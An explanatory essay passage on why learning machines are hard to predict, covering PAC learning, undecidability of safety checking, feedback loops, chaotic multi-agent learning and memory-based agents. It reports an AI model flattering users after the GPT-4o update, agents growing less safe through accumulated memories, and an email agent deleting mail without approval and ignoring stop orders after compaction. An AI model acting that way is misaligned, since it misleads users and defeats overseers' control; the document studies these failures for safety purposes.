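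Finally, he says that society cannot do without such machines, because simple, verifiable programs cannot handle planetary exploration, traffic control or medical diagnosis. Even if that is true, it only supports using trained models, which manufacturers can freeze before delivery, as most do. A frozen lift controller might serve the conference badly for a week, but it would still carry people.

Matthias concedes that mathematicians may be able to prove that the lifts' average waiting time will eventually approach its minimum, and that statistics can predict the behaviour of many lifts together. He accepts neither as an answer to his question. Even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, he writes in a footnote, this is "not a guarantee against errors of the machine". That is correct, but the failure rate of an ordinary motor is no guarantee either, so by this standard nobody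 can predict the behaviour of a conventional robot. His dismissal makes some sense when deciding whom to blame for one executive's lost half hour, but not when a hospital is deciding whether to buy a robot.

He concludes from the makers' lack of control that nobody can justly be held responsible for what learning machines do, and he calls this the responsibility gap. Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, agree that makers may be unable to predict such machines exactly, but deny that responsibility always requires control. The law already makes parents, pet owners and manufacturers pay for some damage they did not control, and it can do the same for learning machines. This reply deals with compensation and leaves moral blame largely open. Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, argues that using machines nobody controls and accepting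 that nobody answers for them are two separate decisions, and that the technology forces neither. European law has since moved in the same direction. The directive from the Council of the European Union (2024) applies no-fault liability to software, and according to the *EU product liability directive 101 chart*, a product's ability to keep learning after sale counts in judging whether it is defective. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the directive, according to the European Parliament.

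### Learning from examples and the problem of induction

Marino and Tamburrini argue that makers cannot exactly predict a learning robot's behaviour, because the robot learns general rules from examples. It uses cases it has met to draw conclusions about cases it has not, and such conclusions are hard to justify, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of induction. This makes it hard for a manual to guarantee, as a buyer would like, that the robot will behave in a certain way under normal conditions.

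The theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning comes closest to the guarantee the buyer wants. A learning method meets its standard if, for any chosen error rate ε and risk δ, it can use a reasonable number of random examples to find a rule that is wrong in at most a fraction ε of new cases. The probability that it fails to find such a rule must be at most δ. "Approximately" refers to ε and "probably" to δ.

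A simple case shows where the guarantee comes from. Suppose the robot has to recognise wet floors in camera images, and chooses from a list of N possible rules, one of which is correct. It keeps any rule that agrees with all m of its training examples. A bad rule, one that is wrong more often than ε, agrees with all m examples with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than exp(−εm). There are at most N bad rules, so the chance that any of them survives is below N × exp(−εm). Setting this equal to δ gives

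m = (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

If the list has only one rule and δ is 5%, this comes to 3/ε, the same as for a test run without failures. The training examples test many rules at once, and a longer list needs more examples because it is more likely that some bad rule passes by luck. For a thousand rules, an error rate of 1% and a risk of 5%, the robot needs about 990 examples. For the same error rate and risk, a small network with a million weights of eight bits each has so many possible settings that the formula requires about 550 million. Networks often do well with far fewer examples, but this guarantee does not apply to them in that case.

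Marino and Tamburrini point out that its assumptions are hard to check in practice. The list must contain a rule close to the correct one, but nobody can check this for recognising a tiger in a picture, because nobody can write down the correct rule. Every training example must have the right label, and the examples must come from the same fixed probability distribution as later cases. The braking robot's move from a dry ward to a mopped corridor breaks that last condition.

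Even where the assumptions hold, the guarantee limits how often the rule is wrong, but not how much harm its errors do. A rule with a 1% error rate might make all its mistakes about the shiny floor outside the physiotherapy room, where patients are learning to walk again. Marino and Tamburrini stress that these rare errors may be disastrous.

Most builders work without such a guarantee and instead measure performance on examples they kept out of training. The result can mislead them if the system overfits, meaning that the learned rule fits accidental features of the examples. Marino and Tamburrini cite an experiment on decision trees, a simple kind of learned rule, in which overfitting reduced accuracy by 10 to 25% on most of five tasks with noisy data. Builders have to assume that their examples are representative, and Marino and Tamburrini find this assumption as hard to justify as the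 conclusions that human scientists draw from observation.

The problem of induction also applies to conventional machines. An engineer who tests a thousand brake pads and predicts how the next one will wear assumes that it resembles the others. The engineer has better grounds for this assumption, because physics explains why pads made of the same material wear alike, while no comparable theory covers pictures of corridors. The problem also applies in full to a network that has stopped learning. The network that identified bears by the snow behind them had made a bad induction before anyone used it. A robot that learns on the ward keeps making inductions, from examples that nobody chose or labelled.

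### Limits that hold for fixed programs too

Some writers argue on mathematical grounds that nobody can predict learning machines. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will stop or run for ever. Rice's theorem (1953) extends this result to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, which would include never giving an unsafe command.

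*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the theorem to AI with a short proof. Suppose a perfect checker can read any program and report whether it is safe. A programmer could then write a program that contains a copy of the checker and runs it on the program's own code. If the checker reports "safe", the program does something unsafe. If it reports "unsafe", the program behaves safely. The checker is wrong either way, so no perfect checker can exist. The program in the proof does not learn, so the limit applies to conventional software as much as to learning machines.

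The limit rules out only a single method that works for all programs, and engineers just have to check their own program. Melo and colleagues recommend building systems from operations that have already been proved safe and that stay safe in combination. They also point out that a fixed network with inputs of a fixed length always finishes its calculation, so somebody could in principle try every input. A network that reads one 16-bit distance measurement has 65,536 possible inputs, which a computer can check almost at once. But a grey camera image of 100 by 100 pixels, at eight bits each, has 2 to the power of 80,000 possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits and far too many to check. A fixed network can therefore surprise its makers even though they could in theory work out everything it will do.

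If a system runs the network in a loop, feeding its output back in until some goal is reached, it is no longer guaranteed to finish. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that ends the loop after a set number of steps. The title of their journal version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), overstates the result. As they explain in the preprint, a machine that always halts can be checked in principle, but it may still fail the check, and the check may take impossibly long.

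Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, extends Rice's theorem to programs that rewrite themselves. He treats the change as a fixed operation that turns any program into its successor, and assumes that it makes at least one safe program unsafe. He proves that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the change will preserve its status as safe or unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "keeps its status after the change", so the same limit applies to fixed and self-modifying programs.

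Gumbau Mezquita's theorem rules out a general method for certifying that arbitrary programs are safe, but proofs about a particular update rule remain possible, especially one that its designer kept simple for this purpose. The braking rule never stops changing, yet a few lines of algebra prove that d always stays within its limits. He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting safety certificate, which goes further than his theorem, though he also notes that self-modifying systems need not be unsafe.

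In his paper, he also makes the more practical point that checking takes time, even when the question is decidable. A robot that updates after every trip must therefore either wait for the result before its next delivery or drive unchecked.

Learning can itself create a barrier to prediction. In a matrix game, each player picks from a list of actions and a table gives the payoffs. Suppose the players are learning programs that keep adjusting their choices in response to one another. *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* (2022) proves that for some games, no general method can determine whether the learners will ever reach a given state, even with full knowledge of the learning rule, the starting point, the payoffs and the surroundings. The proof concerns idealised learners, whose probabilities of choosing each action change smoothly and with unlimited precision, so it does not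 apply directly to two robots in a corridor.

A learner's average performance can remain predictable even in such games. *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex* (2021) shows that learners in these games can imitate essentially any pattern of behaviour, but in the paper's example the average regret quickly falls to zero. Regret is the difference between what a learner earned and what it would have earned by always playing the best single action. An observer could therefore predict that the learner will do about as well as that action in the long run, without being able to predict its next move.

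### What learning adds

Limits on general checkers, opaque networks and doubtful samples affect even machines that never learn in operation. Learning in operation also makes a machine's behaviour depend on its history. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems*, describe this using philosophy's distinction between a type and its tokens, the individual examples of it. Authorities that approve cars or aircraft examine a type, assuming that the thousandth unit will behave like the one they tested. Once units start learning "in the wild", they behave differently from one another, even though the type still has one correct design.

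Porter and colleagues add that it becomes hard to tell a design error from a learning error. An investigator of the braking robot's collision would find that the update rule had worked as written and that every measurement was correct. One could blame the designer for leaving out a safety margin, or the twenty dry stops for teaching the robot a distance that was too short. The fixed robot's collision can only be blamed on the designer, who set its 1.0 m distance.

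A designer who cannot know a robot's history may still be able to estimate which histories are likely. Suppose each stop has a one in ten chance of being on a wet floor. In the long run, d averages 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.66 m and nearly always stays within 0.1 m of that. The designer can therefore predict that the whole fleet will brake about half a metre too late whenever someone steps out on a wet floor, which is reason enough to reject the rule before any robot reaches a ward.

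The prediction requires knowing how often the floors are wet, which is not part of the design. It also assumes that the robot's behaviour does not affect how often it meets wet floors. If the robot also learned to avoid corridors where it had stopped badly, it would meet fewer wet floors and its braking distance would shrink further, making the next mopped corridor it could not avoid more dangerous.

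## How a learning machine's own actions shape what it learns next

A robot that learns to avoid corridors where it has stopped badly is in a feedback loop, because its actions affect the data from which it learns next. The experiences in the update equation then depend on both the hospital and the robot's earlier choices. The EU's AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems that keep learning to reduce the risk from such loops. A loop can arise from the machine's own choices, from people's reactions to it, or from other machines learning at the same time.

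### A corridor the robot stops trying

Suppose a bed or a cleaning trolley blocks the north corridor on one trip in ten, and each delivery robot follows a crude rule of never using the corridor again once it finds it blocked. One robot in ten meets a blockage on its first trip. The others run the same risk on every later trip, so after n trips only 0.9ⁿ of the robots still use the corridor, which is 35% after ten trips and 12% after twenty. Every robot eventually stops using the corridor, after ten trips on average, even though the corridor is still blocked only one time in ten.

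The robot cannot discover its mistake, because only another trip would show that the corridor is usually clear. If it instead gets through on its first try in a corridor that is blocked nine times in ten, it goes back and soon discovers that mistake. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) named this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. The paper offered the effect as an explanation of why people and organisations seem averse to risk. Anyone who repeats what worked and drops what failed will come to avoid uncertain options, even without disliking risk.

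A milder rule helps, since a robot that gives up only after two blockages in a row lasts 110 trips on average. But *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) proves that the bias remains even if the learner never abandons the disappointing option and only tries it less often.

Suppose the north corridor is clear 90% of the time, and each robot makes one trip through it. A robot that gets through makes ten more trips there, and one that doesn't makes only one more. Each robot then estimates how often the corridor is clear from all its trips. Robots that got through the first time estimate 91% on average. Those that didn't estimate 45% on average, because the failure is one of only two trips. The average over all robots is 0.9 × 91% + 0.1 × 45%, or about 86%, which is below the true 90%. If the robots that failed at first had also made ten more trips, the average would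 have been exactly 90%.

Pooling the robots' records removes the bias. Under the crude rule, a hundred robots make about 1,000 trips in total before the last one gives up, and they meet about 100 blockages, which gives the correct figure of 90% clear trips. The average of their separate estimates is only 74%, because a robot that gave up after one trip counts as much as one that made forty. A manufacturer that collects records of every trip can therefore detect an error that no robot could find in its own log.

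How much the loop matters depends on what the robot does instead. If it takes the south corridor and that route is only ten seconds longer, the mistake matters little. The designer could also make the robot try the north corridor again on every twentieth delivery. Retrying is reasonable when a failed attempt wastes a minute, but it is a poor way to test whether a robot can now stop on a wet floor, because a failed attempt could injure someone.

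### People who react to the machine

A bank's computer estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default, so the bank charges a high interest rate, and the high rate makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce "performative" predictions, which influence the outcomes they predict. Traffic forecasts also influence traffic when drivers act on them.

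In place of the fixed probability distribution that PAC learning assumes, Perdomo and colleagues use a distribution D(θ) that depends on the model's parameters θ. They measure a model by its performative risk,

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

Here Z is one case that comes up in use, ℓ is the loss (a measure of how wrong the model is on that case), and E is the average over cases. The parameters appear twice because they determine both the model's answers and the cases that come up. An engineer who tests a new version on last month's data is testing it on cases that people produced in response to the old version.

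Developers usually respond to outdated data by retraining. In the simplest form of retraining, each round picks the parameters with the lowest average loss on the data that resulted from using the previous version. If a round returns the parameters it started from, the model is called performatively stable, and more retraining will not change it.

Suppose the robots forecast how many people will be in the north corridor at noon, and a screen by the lifts shows the forecast. Some staff who see a high number take another route, so the actual count is 60 minus half the forecast. The system retrains every night by making that day's count the next day's forecast. If the first forecast is 60, the next four are 30, 45, 37.5 and 41.25, and later forecasts settle at 40, where forecast and count agree.

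If staff react more strongly, the count might be 88 minus 1.2 times the forecast. A forecast of 40 would still come true, but retraining does not reach it. A forecast of 45 leads to a count of 34, a forecast of 34 leads to 47.2, and a forecast of 47.2 leads to 31.4. The error grows by a fifth every day.

Perdomo and colleagues prove the general rule. Retraining settles on a single stable point, wherever it starts, if

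ε < γ/β.

The sensitivity ε is the most the data can shift per unit change in the parameters. The other two numbers describe the loss. γ is the least the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, and β limits how sharply its slope changes when the parameters or the data change. For the squared error of a single forecast, γ and β are equal, so the threshold is 1. The mild reaction of 0.5 is below this threshold and the strong one of 1.2 is above it. If any one of the theorem's conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In one such case, applied to the hospital, everybody avoids a corridor forecast as busy and uses one forecast as empty, so the forecast alternates between the two forever and is wrong every day.

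Later work has found more cases in which retraining settles. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that retraining on data from several earlier rounds, instead of only the latest, reaches a stable point for a broader class of problems. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), any learning method whose average regret falls to zero converges to performative stability. Some problems have no single stable model, as the flipping forecast shows, so this convergence does not always mean that the system settles on one version.

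A learning system can settle on a bad result. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases in which retraining converges to the point of highest performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and best models lie close together under certain conditions on the loss, but their bound on the distance grows with ε. In practice, a loop can settle on a poor result while its forecasts look excellent. If the robots predict few evening samples from a ward and so visit only once, nurses start carrying samples to the laboratory themselves. The prediction of few samples is then accurate, but the ward has lost most of its evening service.

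Engineers could use these results to check a loop before release if they knew ε, but they usually have to estimate it from how people have reacted so far. The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same reaction, but staff may stop looking at the screen after it has misled them for a week.

### Tay and the GPT-4o update

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that wrote on Twitter in the style of a young American. Fortune (2016) reported at the launch that Tay was supposed to get smarter the more people talked to it, and would record conversations to tailor its language to particular users. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that within hours Tay was repeating users' racially and politically charged remarks, and that it eventually produced its own. A Microsoft spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by some users. Microsoft took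 Tay offline within a day and apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016).

Learning explains at most part of what the chatbot Tay did, although people often cite it as proof of what learning in operation can do. Some of its tweets copied users' words, which a program that has stopped learning can also do, so only the remarks it composed later could be evidence of learning. The case is better evidence that a failure rate measured with well-meaning testers does not carry over to users who are trying to make the system fail. If the system learns from those users, they also supply its training examples.

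In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, by training and releasing a new version. The model did not learn while it was talking to users, but their reactions shaped the new version, so there was still a feedback loop that included the company.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that led a model to flatter its users. In one stage of training, the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believes that this signal, together with other changes that had each looked beneficial alone, weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged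 impulsive actions.

OpenAI's automated tests had generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, the tendency to please the user whatever the consequences. A trial with a small number of users also went well, but it relied partly on thumbs ratings, so it was badly suited to exposing a model that had learned to earn them. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, and later said this was the wrong decision. In its first statement, which Willison quotes in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

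OpenAI released the new version on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It could do this because it still had the previous version unchanged and had one release to examine. Expert testers had come closest to catching the fault, but a recommender that updates itself every ten minutes leaves them no time to test each version.

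### Learners that adapt to one another

If several robots in a hospital learn at once, each has to adapt to others that are adapting to it. *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game* (Sato, Akiyama and Farmer, 2002) studied the smallest version of this problem, two learners playing rock-paper-scissors repeatedly. Each learner has a probability for each of the three moves and updates these probabilities by a rule that involves no chance. It raises the probability of a move that does better than its own average against the opponent's current mix of moves, and lowers the probability of one that does worse.

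In rock-paper-scissors, game theory recommends playing each move a third of the time, since nobody can exploit that strategy. The simulated learners never settled on it. When ties were worth nothing, their probabilities of choosing each move cycled in regular patterns. When a tie benefited one player at the other's expense, some starting points led to chaos, meaning motion that never repeats and that magnifies tiny differences. Sato and colleagues found that the starting points for regular and chaotic motion were so finely mixed that nobody can predict which will follow from an arbitrary start.

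The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, measures how fast differences grow. If two copies of a system start a tiny distance δ apart, then after time t they are about

δ × exp(λt)

apart, until the distance becomes as large as the system allows. For the braking robot λ is negative. Each stop shrinks the gap between two robots on the same floor by a tenth, so λ is ln 0.9, or about −0.105 per stop, and their starting values soon stop mattering. In rock-paper-scissors the largest exponents were about 0.05 to 0.06 per unit of the model's time. At 0.05, an error in the starting values grows tenfold every 46 units. An observer who knows them to one part in a million, and can tolerate an error of one part in ten, can forecast about 230 units ahead. Measuring the start a thousand times more precisely adds only 138 units. A positive exponent thus leaves short forecasts possible but makes long ones hopelessly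 expensive.

Rock-paper-scissors could be a special case, so Galla and Farmer, in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2011, journal version 2013), generated two-player games at random, with 50 possible moves for each player, and let simulated players learn them. They give no single percentage of chaotic games because the result depended on the players' memory and payoffs. Learning tended to settle when players forgot quickly and one player's gain was nearly the other's loss. It tended to become chaotic, over a wide range of conditions, when players had long memories and their payoffs were largely unrelated. In the most complex cases, a move could be almost impossible for long periods, with a probability as low as 10⁻⁷², and then suddenly become very likely. Galla and Farmer argue that no reasonable amount of past data would let an observer forecast such behaviour.

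Learning is harder to predict with more players. Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016) calculate in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* that the range of conditions in which learners settle on a single outcome shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows. Their games are random and their learners idealised, whereas the interactions of robots in a hospital's corridors are not random. The robots of one hospital also share a goal, and in the paper's simulations players with similar interests and long memories usually settled, though there were several possible outcomes.

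Even learners with shared interests may not settle into stable behavior. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, examined a very large population of learners that repeatedly choose between two routes, each of which gets slower as more of them use it. The population settles if all of them learn slowly. It becomes chaotic, whatever they believed at the start, if they all learn fast enough and one route is slower than the other under the same traffic. A designer who controls a whole fleet can therefore choose a slow learning rate, but a hospital with robots from several manufacturers may have nobody who can set the rate for all of them.

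Interaction can also change behaviour without any learning. In *Interaction Creates Dynamical AI Behavior Absent in Isolation* (Li, Huo and Johnson, 2026), when one frozen copy of GPT-2, a small, old language model, sent messages to another, one class of output rose from about 4% to about 25% of the second copy's rounds.

### Chaotic but bounded

Chaotic motion can stay forever within a limited region, which *Chaos in reason* (2026) calls a bounded set, while nearby paths inside it separate exponentially. Chaos therefore does not mean that anything can happen. However wildly the rock-paper-scissors players behave, their probabilities stay between 0 and 1.

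Long-run averages can be predictable, as regret is in matrix games. In the rock-paper-scissors game, every player's average payoff was the same as under the recommended mix, although the payoff on a single step could be much better or worse. Bielawski and colleagues prove that the average number of learners on each route and the route's average cost approach the values they would have if the learners had settled.

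The average behavior of chaotic learners can be predictable, but the averages can hide a loss. Suppose each robot in the north corridor loses seven seconds for every robot there, itself included, and each robot in the south corridor loses three. With three robots in the north and seven in the south, every robot loses 21 seconds, and the fleet loses 210. Now suppose the fleet alternates between having all ten robots in the south and having six in the north and four in the south. The average number of robots and the average delay in each corridor stay the same, but the fleet loses 300 seconds every time, because most robots are in a corridor when it is crowded. Bielawski and colleagues find the same effect in their model, where the total delay is higher under chaos than in the settled state.

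Bounds that come from the learning process may also be too wide to help. If six robots in the north corridor would block an emergency bed, a guarantee that their number stays between zero and ten does not keep the corridor clear. The hospital needs a rule that admits at most three robots at a time, which a controller outside the learning process can enforce.

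## Agents that change through memory, notes and tools

A robot whose network never changes can still learn in operation if the software around the network keeps notes, so a hospital can't rule out learning machines just by buying robots with fixed networks. Many software agents now learn this way. Such an agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program called the scaffold. The scaffold gives the model text, carries out the actions the model requests, such as opening a file or sending a message, and adds the results to the text. The model works only from this text, called its context, which starts afresh in each session. Anything the scaffold puts into the context can therefore change what the agent does, even though the model's weights stay the same. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), most popular agents share this design, including OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude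 Code and Google's Gemini CLI.

### One cycle of learning from notes

Suppose such an agent plans the delivery robot's trips. The planner reads requests from the wards, chooses the order of trips and gives the driving software its destinations. On Monday it sends the robot to ward 5 with next week's menus. Nobody is at the desk, so the robot leaves the menus on the counter, and a nurse later gives the trip the highest rating.

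After the trip, the scaffold prompts the model to write down anything worth keeping. The model writes that on ward 5 the robot can leave items on the counter when the desk is empty. That was fine for menus, but the model doesn't mention menus in the note.

On Thursday the pharmacy asks the robot to take painkillers to ward 5. The scaffold retrieves the three notes closest in meaning to the request, including the counter note because it concerns the same ward. The robot leaves the painkillers on the counter, where any visitor could take them. Without the note, the planner would have made the robot wait for a nurse.

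Every part of the software worked as its makers intended. The rating rewarded a shortcut that was harmless in that case, the note left out the condition that made it harmless, the search retrieved the note in the wrong case, and the model followed it. The cycle can also fail if the search misses a useful warning or the model ignores it. Shortcuts are especially likely to stay in memory because, as *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes, such agents tend to store the runs that earned good feedback.

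Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, write the agent's behaviour as

y = π([x; M(x)]).

Here x is the new task, M(x) is the set of notes retrieved for it, and π is the frozen model, which turns the combined text of x and M(x) into an action y. An engineer who tests the planner before delivery runs π with an empty or early set of notes. The notes correspond to the braking robot's learned distance d, since each new note depends on the earlier ones and on what has just happened.

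Besides changing its notes, an agent may edit the file of standing instructions it reads at the start of each session, save small programs it has written as tools, or change its workflow, the sequence of steps it follows to handle a task.

### The misevolution experiments

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested how such changes affect safety. They call an agent's changes to itself "misevolution" when they lead to harmful results that nobody intended. They studied changes to the agent's model weights, memory, tools and workflow.

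To test the memory route, they had a programming agent work through a standard set of software repairs three times and draw strategies from its own attempts. They then gave it requests for harmful code. The agent refused 99.4% of these requests before it had any memory, but only 54.4% with those strategies in its context. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The model's weights were the same in both tests.

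A hospital planner would seldom receive requests like these, but a second memory test is closer to its work. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and their ratings, followed by a new request. In one, a medical agent that had earned good ratings for reassuring people offered reassurance and breathing exercises to a user who had been shot. In more than 60% of cases, leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose actions like those that had been rated well over actions that served the user or the business. No model did so without the histories. The researchers deliberately made the histories misleading, so these figures measure how models respond to a misleading record, not how often an agent would build up such a record by itself.

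They also followed one simulated customer service agent for 100 rounds, checking it with ten test requests every ten rounds. It stayed safe until round 60, then suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund shortly before and received a high rating. Ten requests are too few to measure the size of the change well, but the event behind it can be identified from the logs. By contrast, agents that retrained their own weights became less safe gradually, over 200 training steps.

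To test the tool route, the researchers gave agents built on eight models 25 pairs of similar tasks. The agent could write a tool for the first task and reuse it for the second, which contained a security risk. On average, 65.5% of the second runs were unsafe. The saved tool was faulty in 34.5% of all second runs. In another 31%, the tool was sound but the agent left out a check that the new case needed. An agent that had saved nothing might also leave out that check. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records, then used it on medical data, where the tool left in ages and postcodes that can identify a patient.

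Agents were also poor at vetting external tools. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in 371 copies of popular software projects, and the best model rejected 27 of them.

In the workflow test, a program spent 20 rounds improving the steps by which an agent wrote code, judging them only by how well the code worked. The share of harmful requests that the agent refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The improved workflow, which produced three answers and combined them, looked harmless. But the combining step tended to favor more detailed answers, which were often more harmful when the request was harmful.

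Instructing the programming agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision raised refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below 99.4%. The same instruction cut unsafe choices in the 40 cases from an average of 71.8% to 51.4%.

### Harmless notes and unsafe actions

Zhao and Zhang's group at the Harbin Institute of Technology tested the effect of memory separately, using seven models and two memory systems. All the notes came from harmless tasks. In one test, the agents controlled a simulated household robot, and the researchers measured the share of dangerous instructions they carried out. After the agents collected notes, that share rose from 21.2% to 29% for GPT-4o and from 30.1% to 39% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. All seven models became less safe on this test and on both web-based ones.

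Longer contexts can degrade a model's performance regardless of content, so the researchers replaced the notes with filler, which consisted of extra system instructions of equal length. In a test of the memory system that keeps adding notes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out 36.8% of the dangerous instructions when it had the notes and 26.8% when it had the filler. The difference therefore came from the content of the notes. Zhao and colleagues explain that notes from successful tasks describe how to get things done but rarely when to stop. They saw no recovery in runs of up to 800 steps.

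Storing examples of refusals reduced the unsafe behaviour, but the agents then also refused harmless requests and completed fewer ordinary tasks. In the hospital, this would mean fewer painkillers left on counters but more undelivered meals.

*MemEvoBench* (2026) found the same pattern with a more elaborate memory system. When its testers removed the memory, unsafe answers dropped substantially.

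### When memory improves an agent

Companies build these systems because memory can make agents much better at their work. *Agent memory* (Rijo, 2026) reports a 39% gain on Anthropic's internal agent evaluation. Some of that gain may come from removing clutter rather than from memory, since Anthropic also reports a 29% gain on an internal search evaluation from clearing old tool results out of the context alone. *The "Awakening Moment" for Agents* (2026), by the start-up EverMind, claims that a mid-sized model solved 234.8% more software problems once it could turn past tasks into written procedures. EverMind made both the product and the test, and a relative figure like this could describe a rise from 3% to 10% or from 20% to 67%.

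Independent work also finds gains from memory, but they may not last. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) tested agents that used a model to keep rewriting their experience into general lessons. The lessons helped at first, then helped less, and could end up worse than no memory. The updating was at fault rather than the experience, because the same records gave good or bad lessons depending on how the agent updated them. On a stream of abstract puzzles, agents that could choose whether to condense their records mostly kept them raw, and they were twice as accurate as agents that had to condense theirs.

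An agent that keeps every memory can perform worse than one that keeps none. *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a study in which an agent that only ever added to its memory scored 0.21 after the facts had changed, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. For example, if ward 5 moves to another floor, an agent with a hundred notes about the old route is worse off than one with no notes.

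An agent can also lose earlier abilities as its memory, tools or workflow change, much as a network does when new training overwrites old weights. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) found such losses in all four kinds of change it tested. The losses from memory changes were small, and protecting the memory entries with the best track record cut the average loss from 2.3% to 0.7%.

### Instructions lost in a summary

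Language models can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session approaches the limit, the scaffold usually prompts the model to summarise the work so far, discards the original text and continues from the summary. Engineers call this compaction. It is a form of learning in operation in which the agent selects which information to keep.

Suppose a ward manager asks the planner to list delivery requests that look out of date, but to cancel none until she agrees. When the planner's context fills up, the summary describes the task as clearing out old requests, with 140 of 600 checked. It leaves out the manager's condition, so the planner starts cancelling requests.

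Something similar seems to have happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta. She asked an agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, to suggest what to archive or delete in her inbox, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and by her account, quoted by Willison, the agent lost the instruction when that happened. Screenshots show it working on mass deletions while she ordered it to stop three times in three minutes.

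The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records the case as Yue reported it, and the explanation relies on her account. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" she could find, but may have missed one. A lost instruction alone also does not explain why the agent continued after new orders to stop.

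Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated this situation in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They gave an agent a mailbox and the same kind of instruction, compacted the context once it passed 100,000 tokens (word fragments), and then sent a neutral message such as "continue". In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything without approval before compaction, but it did in 30 of them afterwards. The summary produced by compaction kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. Losing the instruction raised the risk of unapproved deletion from 8% (2 of 25 sessions) to 37% (28 of 75). Repeating the instruction after compaction cut the total from 30 to 13, so the agent sometimes broke the rule even when it was in the context.

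Across a larger set of tests, Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept only 17% of such rules on average. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found that 81% survived in 44 real programming sessions. Wang and colleagues used mostly smaller models and placed a single rule at the start of a long history, which was often assembled from separate conversations. The real sessions came from a commercial product with different models. The loss rate therefore depends heavily on the system, and a hospital would need to measure it for its own planner.

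In the real sessions, summaries dropped 6% of the requirements for what to build, but 36% of the instructions on how to work and 37% of those on what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what is needed to continue the task, and a prohibition is needed only to continue it correctly. A planner that relies on such summaries is therefore much more likely to lose "never enter the isolation room" than "deliver to ward 5".

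Repeated summaries make the loss worse because each one is based on the last. In long programming tasks with three rules against cheating, about one rule was missing after the first compaction, two after the tenth and 2.65 on average by the thirtieth. Two of the models with the largest contexts still scored about the same however often the researchers forced compaction. A hospital that measured only completed deliveries would not notice the missing rules. Salle and colleagues did not find that losing rules caused cheating, because the cheating in their runs began before the first compaction.

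In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of a lost rule. Across 1,800 simulated runs with five models, they varied whether the task was urgent, whether the summary left out the limits on the agent's authority, and whether a forbidden action was technically possible. Agents could always finish the task by permitted means. When the limits were missing and the forbidden action was available, agents took it in 55% of runs, and in 62% when the researchers moved to ten new kinds of work. When the researchers restored the limits, the rate fell to zero. Compaction led to no violations when it kept the limits, compared with a violation rate of 87% when it omitted them.

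Ying and colleagues removed the limits on purpose, so their figures measure what happens when limits are lost, not how often they are lost. An agent can also hardly disobey a rule it doesn't have. The more useful result for a designer is that no violation occurred in any run where the forbidden action was impossible. A planner with no command to cancel requests cannot cancel them, even if its summary leaves out the rule against doing so.

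### Reading the notes and predicting the behaviour

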